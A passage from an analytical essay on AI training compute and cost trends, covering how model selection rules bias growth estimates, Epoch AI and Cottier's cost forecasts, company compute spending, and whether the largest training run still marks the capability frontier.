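where ln is the natural logarithm. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, notes that this result does not depend on the shape of the scatter. For 120 models it gives 5.4 records. Sevilla and colleagues counted 26 in a dataset of about that size, even after removing the two AlphaGo programs. So many records would be very unlikely if compute had no upward trend.

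Yang had earlier asked the same question about the Olympics, where records are also broken more often than the theory without a trend predicts. Yang tested whether a growing population of athletes could explain this. If the number of competitors grows by a factor of a between Games, the chance of a new record at each Games approaches (a − 1)/a. Krug reports that Yang estimated a at 1.08, which gives a chance of only 7%, far too low to explain how often records are broken. Ballerini and Resnick responded with a model in which the athletes themselves improve.

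With a steady upward trend, the chance that the next model sets a record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. For one convenient shape of scatter, the Gumbel distribution, Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give a formula that amounts to

chance of a record = 1 − e^(−c / b)

where c is the rise in the trend from one model to the next and b measures the width of the scatter. The 2022 study has about eight milestone systems a year and a trend of 0.65 OOM a year, so c is about 0.08. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 OOM, b is 0.78 and about one model in ten should set a record. The study's count since 2009 is roughly 15 in 100, which is reasonably close for such a simple model.

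Franke and colleagues also found that a trend affects records much less when the scatter has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. This result mathematically supports Sevilla and colleagues' warning about fitting trends to record-setting models.

### The effect of having more models

If the same number of models appears each year and the scatter keeps the same width, the largest models stay a constant distance above the trend on average, so their compute grows at the same rate as the typical model's. The growth rates can differ only if the number of models or the width of the scatter changes.

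Suppose the scatter follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula for the expected value at any rank. For the largest of n values it becomes

expected maximum = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n − 1) dx

The result is in standard deviations above the average. Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a value lies below x. The formula is multiplied by n because any of the n values could be the largest, and Φ(x) is raised to the power n − 1 because the other n − 1 values must all lie below it.

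This number grows slowly. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists the average distance between the largest and smallest values as 3.078 standard deviations for a sample of 10 and 5.015 for a sample of 100. By symmetry, the largest value lies half that distance above the average, at 1.54 and 2.51. For bigger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut:

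expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln(n)) + 0.942)^4

With 1,000 models, the expected maximum is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Increasing the number of models from 10 to 100 raises the expected maximum by 0.97 standard deviations, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

Suppose that the number of new models rises from 10 a year to 100 a year over a decade, and that their compute is scattered around the trend by 1 order of magnitude (OOM). The largest model of the year starts 1.54 OOM above the trend and ends 2.51 OOM above it, which adds about 0.1 OOM a year to the growth of the largest models. If the average grows 4.1x a year (0.61 OOM), the largest will grow about 5.1x (0.71 OOM), although no developer has increased its compute any faster.

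The result is close to the 5.3x that Epoch AI found for its top-10 models, but it only illustrates the mechanism and does not prove that it caused the difference. The calculation uses the largest model of each year rather than the top 10, and the result depends heavily on the scatter. Epoch AI's average squared prediction error for notable models was 3.27, which implies a scatter of about 1.8 orders of magnitude if the error is in squared orders of magnitude. With that scatter, the same increase in the number of models would raise growth from 4.1x to about 6.1x, which is higher than Epoch AI's 5.3x.

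The assumed rise in numbers is plausible, since Epoch AI's fit includes ten systems from 2010 and 2011 combined and Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. But some of that increase may come from better coverage of recent work. Adding forgotten small models to a database increases n without changing the size of the largest model, so the formula would exaggerate the effect.

Increasing scatter has a similar effect. *On the records* (2017) contrasts steady drift, which represents an improving base level, with increasing variance, which can represent more participants or more varied performances. If 10 models appear every year but their scatter grows from 1 to 1.5 OOM over a decade, the largest model gains an extra 0.08 OOM a year, which raises its growth from 4.1x to 4.9x a year.

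The scatter could also widen if compute estimates became less accurate. For example, developers might become so secretive that the error in these estimates rises over a decade from almost nothing to a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, about a factor of three. With 100 models a year, the largest estimate would then rise by an extra 0.3 OOM over the decade, or 0.03 OOM a year, and growth of 4.1x a year would look like 4.4x.

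One way to limit false records is to count a model only if it beats the old record by a set multiple. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews the mathematics of such "geometric records". A multiple of three would exclude many models whose lead is smaller than the uncertainty in their compute, but not AlphaGo Master, which had a 22-fold lead.

### Language models catching up

A growth rate can also combine two phases of one group's history. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, more than twice the rate for all notable models. Epoch AI started its analysis in June 2017, when Google introduced the Transformer, because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier language models.

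Language models' compute could grow this fast because they were catching up with the frontier. If the frontier grows 5x a year (0.7 OOM) and a group of models starts 100 times below it, catching up in four years takes an extra 0.5 OOM a year, for total growth of about 16x a year. Once the group reaches the frontier, its growth falls to 5x a year. A single line fitted to eight years of evenly spread data would show growth of about 9x a year, which is too low for the first four years and too high for the last four.

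For the ten largest language models, a single line fitted to the whole period gives compute growth of 10x a year, but a line that changes slope in mid-2020 gives 5.0x a year after the change. The date of the change is uncertain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021, and GPT-3 came out near the middle of that interval. The later rate is also uncertain, because allowing a jump as well as a change of slope raises it to 6.7x. Epoch AI accepts that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7x a year.

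The slowdown is much harder to see among all notable language models than among the ten largest. A line with a change of slope beat a straight one in 98% of resamples for the ten largest, but in only 23% for all notable language models. This may be because smaller developers were still catching up after the leaders had slowed, or because the scatter among ordinary models hides the change. The broader sample alone gives little reason to reject steady growth of 9.5x a year.

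### The Z-score rule and the top 10

Two analysts who both want to follow the largest models can get quite different growth rates from the same data. In Epoch AI's results, compute grows 3.7x a year under the Z-score rule and 5.3x under the top-10 rule, a difference due entirely to the selection rule. That difference, 0.16 orders of magnitude a year, is larger than the difference between the top-10 models and all notable models (0.11).

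The number of models probably explains much of the difference in growth rates. If models are normally scattered around the trend, the Z-score rule always selects the top 22%, which average 1.34 standard deviations above the trend. Adding models enlarges this group but doesn't raise its average relative to the trend, so its compute should grow at about the same rate as that of the whole sample. Epoch AI's results are consistent with this, since the intervals for the Z-score group (3.4x to 4.0x) and for all notable models (3.7x to 4.6x) overlap.

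The top 10 becomes more selective as the sample grows. The top 10 of 20 models are the upper half and lie on average 0.80 standard deviations above the trend, while the top 10 of 200 are the top 5% and lie 2.06 above it. If the number of competing models rose from 20 to 200 over a decade, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, compute for the top 10 would grow by an extra 0.13 OOM a year. If compute for the whole sample grew 4.1x a year, it would grow 5.5x a year for the top 10 and still 4.1x for the Z-score group. This calculation simplifies Epoch AI's method, which ranks each model against all earlier ones and not only those of the same period.

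The top 10 suits someone who wants to know how large the leading projects have become, because the number of leading projects need not grow with the number of published papers. The Z-score rule selects a fixed share of the field, so it includes more second-rank models as the field grows.

### How long the rates can stay apart

The training compute of the average model cannot keep growing faster than that of the largest models, because the average would eventually overtake the largest. In the 2022 study, however, compute doubled every 5.6 months for ordinary models and every 9.9 months for large-scale ones. In early 2022, the fitted line for large-scale models stood at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 40 times the line for ordinary models at 2 × 10^22. At those growth rates, the lines would meet in less than six years, so at least one of the rates was temporary or wrong.

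Training compute can grow faster for the largest models than for the average model for much longer than the reverse, because there is no limit to how far ahead the largest models can get. This happened in the 2010s. For models released from 2010 to June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models (90% interval: 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for the top 10 (5.9x to 8.0x). At these rates, the gap between the two groups grows by a factor of about 2,000, or 3.3 OOM, in ten years.

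Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in the number of models moved the largest one up by less than 1 OOM relative to the trend. Even with a scatter of 1.8 OOM, it would move up by only about 1.7 OOM. The AlphaGo programs may account for some of the rest, since they appeared late in the period. But the biggest projects very probably increased their compute faster than the field as a whole.

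The two rates have since moved closer together. Growth in the top 10 slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018. Extending the data for notable models from June 2020 to May 2024 raised their growth rate from 3.2x to 4.1x, because the newer models tended to use more compute than the old trend predicted. Language models probably contributed, since their compute was growing quickly and they made up an increasing share of the sample. Epoch AI's fit to notable models released after February 2022 is too uncertain to show whether compute has since grown faster for the average model or for the largest.

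## What the measures say about the cost of training

Compute has grown faster than chips have become cheaper, so training runs cost more every year. The measured growth in cost also depends on which models are counted. In 2023 Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that the cost of training milestone systems was tripling every year, while the cost of training large-scale models was growing about 1.6x per year. Extending these two rates to 2030 gives very different projected costs.

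### From operations to dollars

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier divided each model's training compute by the number of operations a dollar buys:

cost = training compute / FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar = (peak speed of a chip / price of the chip) × utilisation × replacement time

Replacement time is how long a developer uses a chip before buying a better one. Cottier assumed two years for every model, along with 35% utilisation. The formula spreads the price of a chip evenly over the two years, and the cost of a training run includes only the share for the time it uses the chip.

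For GPT-3, the chip was Nvidia's V100. Nvidia lists one version at a peak of 112 trillion FLOP/s, and Cottier put the price at about $9,030. At 35% utilisation the chip performs 39 trillion FLOP/s. Two years is 63 million seconds, so in its working life it performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2.74 × 10^17 for each dollar of its price. That gives

cost of GPT-3 = (3.14 × 10^23) / (2.74 × 10^17) ≈ $1.1 million

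Other assumptions give different answers. At the 24.6 trillion FLOP/s that Patterson and colleagues reported for GPT-3, the cost rises to $1.8 million. Another estimate, based on 25% utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 an hour for each chip, was $4.6 million. Cottier's method implies 52 cents an hour. He thought rental prices were too high for this purpose because they include the cloud company's profit. Google, for example, was offering a 55% discount to customers who committed to three years, and presumably still made money on them. But his formula leaves out networking equipment, staff and electricity, and electricity alone would have added about $167,000 for GPT-3. He thought a model's true cost was probably about twice the figure this method gives, and could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 times that figure.

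Such errors do much less damage to the growth rate, as long as they are similar for every model. In OOM a year,

growth in cost = growth in compute − growth in FLOP per dollar

Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train milestone systems grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Graphics chips' performance per dollar was improving by 0.12 OOM a year, which implies that the cost of training grew by the difference, 0.53 OOM a year. Cottier's fit gave a similar growth rate for cost, 0.51 OOM a year.

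### Cottier's two growth rates

Cottier priced the operations in two ways. For all 124 milestone systems, he estimated performance per dollar from a trend line through 470 graphics chips. For the 48 systems known to have used Nvidia chips, he looked up the price of the actual chip. The second method gave costs about twice as high on average, because developers paid a premium for chips built for data centres. Both methods gave the same slope for the cost trend when he applied them to the same 48 systems.

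| Models | Number | Source of chip prices | OOM per year | 90% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems | 124 | Trend line | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 | 3.2x |
| Milestone systems | 48 | Actual chips | 0.44 | 0.34–0.52 | 2.8x |
| Milestone systems | – | Both combined | 0.49 | 0.37–0.56 | 3.1x |
| Large-scale models | 25 | Trend line | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 1.6x |
| Large-scale models | 6 | Actual chips | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 1.6x |

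The milestone systems date from June 2009 to July 2022, and the large-scale models from October 2015 to June 2022. Cottier started the large-scale group with the models that Sevilla and colleagues had picked out, then added five newer ones by eye, including Google's PaLM and Minerva. He advised readers to give little weight to the fit based on only six models.

The gap between 0.49 and 0.2 is about as wide as the one Sevilla and colleagues found for compute, because cheaper chips lower both rates by the same amount. Cottier attributed the slower growth in the large-scale group mainly to the greater weight it gives to outliers, since early ones such as AlphaGo Zero were so extreme that later ones looked modest beside them. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a later study that Cottier also worked on, selecting models by their distance above the compute trend left out many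 earlier models and produced a flatter cost trend than other rules did. The 2023 group was selected by a similar rule, so part of its slow growth may have come from the rule itself.

Cottier still thought the evidence was strong enough to conclude that the cost of the largest runs was growing more slowly than that of milestone systems in general, but that the difference in growth rates could not stay so large for long. In mid-2022 the large-scale trend line stood at about $1 million and the milestone line at about $80,000. At the fitted rates, the two lines would cross in the second half of 2026.

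### What depended on the choice

Cottier extended both trend lines anyway. By the start of 2030, the average milestone system would cost $500 million to train (90% interval: $90 million to $3 billion), while a large-scale model would cost $80 million (90% interval: $6 million to $700 million). The two forecasts cannot both be right, since large-scale models are by definition well above the average.

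He also asked when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of the output of the United States in 2021. He took this limit from Ajeya Cotra, who had used it in a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The calculation is

year = starting year + (log10(limit) − log10(starting cost)) / growth rate

The most expensive training run in the data was Minerva, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. If the cost grew from there at the milestone rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude per year, it would reach about $234 billion in 2032 (2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) / 0.49, where 11.37 and 6.51 are the base-10 logarithms of the two costs).

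| Starting cost | OOM per year | Year the cost reaches $233 billion | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.49 (milestone rate) | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Minerva, $3.27 million in 2022 | 0.2 (large-scale rate) | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
| $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 (Cottier's own judgement) | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 (after weighing other forecasts) | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

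The 15-year gap between 2032 and 2047 comes entirely from the choice of models. Lohn and Musser's projection was more extreme than either. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, so costs rose about tenfold a year and a single training run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2027.

Cottier's preferred forecast was 2040, and he was open about how much of it was intuition. Combining the milestone and large-scale rates gave 0.39 OOM a year, and at that rate the cost would reach the limit in about 2035. He put the chance of that happening above 10% but no higher than 50%, so he wanted a lower rate. Cotra had argued that raising money would become harder once a run cost around $1 billion, and had expected spending to double only every two years after 2025. Cottier gave her view considerable weight and halved the rate. He also raised the starting cost well above either trend line, because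 other people's estimates for individual models were much higher than his.

### The cost of the ten largest models

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) revisited the question with better price data and a different sample, estimating training costs for top-10 models in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* The full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, finds that costs have grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (0.38 OOM a year), with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

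That figure is for amortised cost. A developer still owns its chips when a run ends, but they are worth less because better ones have come out, and the amortised cost is the value they lost during the run. The researchers assumed that a chip's value falls by 0.14 OOM a year, about 28%. For runs much shorter than a year, they used an approximation:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

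Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. They then added the cost of electricity.

The 2023 method spreads the price of a new $10,000 chip over two years, which comes to 57 cents an hour. The 2024 method would give only 37 cents for the chip alone, but it also includes the rest of the server and the network that links the servers. These roughly double the hardware cost, to about 74 cents an hour before electricity.

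GPT-4 had the highest amortised cost in the study, at $40 million, but buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. The amortised cost is the better guide to what a training run uses up, while the purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer would need. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice the amortised costs on average, but they grew 2.5x a year, nearly the same rate as the other two measures.

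None of these figures includes staff costs. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the researchers also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. If company shares, which make up much of the pay at AI laboratories, are excluded, the staff portion falls to 19–33%.

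The staff figures are rough because, for most models, the researchers counted the people credited on the paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the project. Gemini Ultra has the highest figure partly because Google credited 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Still, staff and experiments clearly add a lot to the cost. GPT-4's hardware cost rises from about $40 million for the final run, including energy, to $90 million for the whole project.

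The sample also consists of the largest models by compute, which are not always the most expensive. Epoch AI now puts OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that played the video game Dota 2, at $4 million, twice as much as GPT-3, which used about five times the compute. AlphaStar used more compute than OpenAI Five and supposedly cost only $100,000. Some of these differences are real, but some probably come from bad data. FLAN 137B is listed at $200,000 and PaLM at $3 million, although PaLM used only 25% more compute and both came from Google.

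The training costs of Google's models are the hardest to estimate because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. The researchers estimated that each TPU cost Google about $5,000, a compromise between the probable cost of making the chip and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. When they left out models trained on TPUs, the estimated growth in cost rose from 2.4x to about 3x a year, so the choice of which hardware to include affects the result about as much as the uncertainty in the fit does.

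### How the 2023 lines fared

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, three years after Minerva. Epoch AI estimates that its training run cost $500 million in 2023 dollars. Cottier's figures from 2023 are in 2020 dollars, so the table raises them by 18% to allow for inflation.

| Method | Cost of the largest run in July 2025 (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Minerva's cost, growing at the large-scale rate | $16 million |
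| Minerva's cost, growing at the milestone rate | $120 million |
| GPT-4's cost, growing at the top-10 rate from 2024 | $300 million |
| Cottier's adjusted forecast from 2023 | $570 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | $500 million |

The forecast based on the milestone rate was too low by a factor of about four, compared with about 30 for the large-scale rate. The milestone forecast's error arose within nine months, when training GPT-4 cost more than four times what that rate implied. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the largest run grew about 3x a year, almost exactly the milestone rate.

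This was not a clean test of either line. Cottier had fitted the milestone line to average systems, but the forecast applied its slope to the most expensive one. A single expensive project can also move a record. The estimates for 2022 and 2025 also come from different methods. The newer method gives about the same cost for PaLM, but it raises the estimate for GPT-3 from $700,000 on the 2023 trend line to $2 million.

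The large-scale line is less far off when compared with the models it was meant to describe. It had reached about $3 million by spring 2024, while the seven models on Epoch AI's list from 2024 onward cost between $3 million and $50 million, with a median of $10 million. The line was therefore too low by a factor of about three for a typical large model, and some of that gap comes from the change of method.

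Cottier's adjusted forecast came closest because it started from a high cost. That was partly luck, since his range for the start of 2025 ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Half a year is too short to test his growth rate of 0.2 OOM a year, but the later study gives some reason to doubt it. Its rate of 0.38 OOM a year almost matches the 0.39 that Cottier got by combining his two groups, before he cut the rate to 0.2. If the cost of the largest run grows at the later study's rate, or 2.4x a year, from Grok 4's $500 million, it will reach $233 billion in 2032, the same year as in the 2023 projection based on the milestone rate.

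Epoch AI says the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but Grok 4 is the only model on its list above $50 million and the only one from 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that some developer would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Nothing on the list comes near that, so either Amodei was wrong or the list is missing the most expensive runs.

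Epoch AI also publishes two growth rates for training cost, 2.4x a year on the page that lists Grok 4 and 3.5x a year on Epoch's dashboard. The lower rate covers large models of every kind since 2016. The higher rate is about what one would expect for the largest language models since 2020, whose compute has grown 5x a year.

### What whole companies spend

A newer measure uses company accounts, so it does not depend on knowing a model's compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

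Anthropic's figures are unusually good because the company published a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that this spending was four times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2025, based on press reports, came close at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders cannot check its growth rate in the same way.

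This spending is not the cost of one training run. It pays for every model the company trains, for its experiments and for answering customers' questions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides up the bill for the first half of each year:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
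| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |

Only the totals and the cost of serving paying customers come from the filing. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them, so the other rows are estimates.

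Even the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months is far more than any one run would cost. Grok 4's estimated cost was $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP. At Grok 4's price, the final run of such a model would cost less than $100 million, which is under 2% of the $5.93 billion. A company's spending can therefore quadruple each year while its largest run grows much more slowly.

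Spending can also rise because compute becomes more expensive. Dwarkesh reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that short-term rental prices have risen more than 40% since February 2026. If a company quadrupled its spending while paying 40% more for each operation, it would get only about 2.9 times as much compute. Anthropic's average price may have risen less, because it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. But large, secure blocks of chips can cost more than the short-term price. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX about twice that price for 110,000 chips.

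Rising chip rental prices would also undermine the methods for estimating the cost of a single training run. Cottier assumed in 2023 that a dollar would buy steadily more operations, and the 2024 study assumed that chips lose more than a quarter of their value every year. If high demand keeps up the value of old chips, the amortised cost of a run will fall while the cost of renting the same chips rises. The two methods gave nearly the same growth rate for models up to 2023, but their estimates would then diverge.

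## Whether the largest training run still produces the most capable system

A list of compute records tracks the frontier only if the largest training runs also produce the most capable models. OpenAI's main models fit this assumption well until 2025, with each whole-numbered GPT using about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed February's GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train.

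### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift from pretraining to post-training, the stage in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made additional post-training much more useful. Tripling post-training compute now helped a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and required far less additional compute because post-training was a small part of the total.

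In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $200 million pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million post-training it. With the new techniques, OpenAI could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

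OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and got a better model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reasoning training needs many experiments and a large supply of specially designed problems, and it takes longer with a big model because the model has to work through each problem. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, which was also cheaper to run. If this account is right, GPT-5 shows what OpenAI could finish by August 2025 and is weak evidence about whether more pretraining had stopped helping.

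The compute figures behind the comparison are poor. Epoch AI's article gives no figure for GPT-5. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which Epoch AI appears to have inferred from the model's test scores. But Epoch AI guesses in the article that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, even $300 million would buy 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the listed figure.

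### Grok 4 and its smaller rivals

Grok 4 is a clearer case because its training compute is better known. In September 2026, 14 months after its release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 used less than a third as much compute as Grok 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the improved methods that other companies had been investing in. Lohn, who had studied the slowdown in the largest runs two years earlier, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

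General progress in methods cannot explain how GPT-5 kept up with Grok 4, which came out only a month earlier. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, or about 10% a month, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). But by December 2026, a typical developer would have needed only about 10^26 FLOP to match Grok 4, so a compute record that has stood for 17 months is a poor guide to the current frontier, even if compute matters as much as ever.

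By mid-2025, the largest training run was no longer a reliable way to identify the most capable model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about 5x a year, or 56x over the same period. Grok 4, the largest run, was still among the best models of mid-2025.

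### The case that scaling only paused

GPT-4.5 is seen as a failure largely because of what people compared it with. It was a clear improvement among OpenAI's models without reasoning, scoring 10 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly what supporters of scaling would expect from a bigger model of the same kind. But o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had already scored higher. GPT-4.5 also outscored Claude 3.6 Sonnet on that index, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it the worse of the two at coding, which was "a big disaster" for the company.

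Transformer argues that two temporary limits held back larger runs. One was the supply of chips. To continue the hundredfold pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. According to You's estimate, this would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total, so it would have had to use around half of them for three months while also needing chips for experiments and customers. Training a model 100 times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You called unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires capacity to grow nearly fivefold a year, which he thought might be feasible.

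The other limit was that post-training for reasoning could not keep producing gains with so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling up post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it again would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

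The shortage of capacity eased quickly. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center could complete that many runs in a month. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the site could supply over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, close to the amount used to train Grok 4. Yet nine months later Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's. Developers had either found better uses for their chips or stopped revealing how much compute they used.

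### What is known of GPT-6

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training took 90 to 120 days at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. That cost is the number of chips multiplied by the hours and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, so it is not independent evidence of the run's size.

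These reports are enough for a rough estimate. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 90 days and 30% utilisation,

100,000 chips × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.30 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

Assuming 120 days and 50% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27. Both figures exceed Grok 4's, which would make GPT-6 Astra the largest run with any public evidence. But the calculation assumes that every chip was used for the final run for the whole period. If half the chip time went to experiments, the lower figure would fall to 3 × 10^26, below Grok 4's. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was probably right, but the compute record remains unconfirmed.

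GPT-6 Astra also narrowly led the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so the largest run may briefly have produced the most capable public model again. However, Infobae reports that Fable 5.1 did better on several tests, including SWE-bench Pro for programming and ProofBench for formal mathematics. By November, 机器之心 reported, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 179.4 to 176.4 on Anthropic's own index. Anthropic had tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's model at its public ones, so the gap probably overstates Claude's lead.

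OpenAI's pretraining losses also began falling faster in 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's chart, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-4.5 had more than a year earlier, but later models improved rapidly. OpenAI credits the faster progress mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

This fits a return to larger runs but does not establish one. Anthropic's loss also fell sharply, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, even though most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Better pretraining also has not brought a matching jump in ability. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no comparable speed-up.

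### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models is the strongest evidence against using the largest run to identify the frontier, because some of those models advanced it with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thought Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan went further, arguing in 机器之心's account that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

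California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. Anthropic's claim of efficiency is good advertising, and outsiders cannot check it. But McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the company was also arguing for rules that would cover more of its own models.

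Claude Mythos 5 may not be one of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A LessWrong post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates that Mythos 5 "probably" used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and that GPT-5.5 "possibly" did too. If this is right, Mythos 5 used 2.6 times as much compute as Grok 4 and holds the record. If Mythos 5 instead used less than 10^26 FLOP, the estimate is at least 13 times too high.

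Outsiders have overestimated Claude's training compute before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a correction from Anthropic, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10^26 FLOP. Estimates based on the number of chips a company owns are especially likely to be too high, because the estimator has to guess how many of those chips were used to train one model.

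Within a company, a larger model still tends to be better when the same people train it in the same way. Anthropic put four models through post-training together: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, from smallest to largest. Fable 5.2 scored 2 points higher than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's index. Between companies, however, differences in method can now outweigh a fivefold difference in compute.

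### What the final run leaves out

An estimate based on parameters and training tokens leaves out reinforcement learning. If that stage uses as much compute as pretraining, the estimate misses half of the total. It is unclear whether Anthropic's figures include this stage. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan says reinforcement learning, experiments and synthetic data still need huge amounts of compute, and he contrasts them with the total for a single training run.

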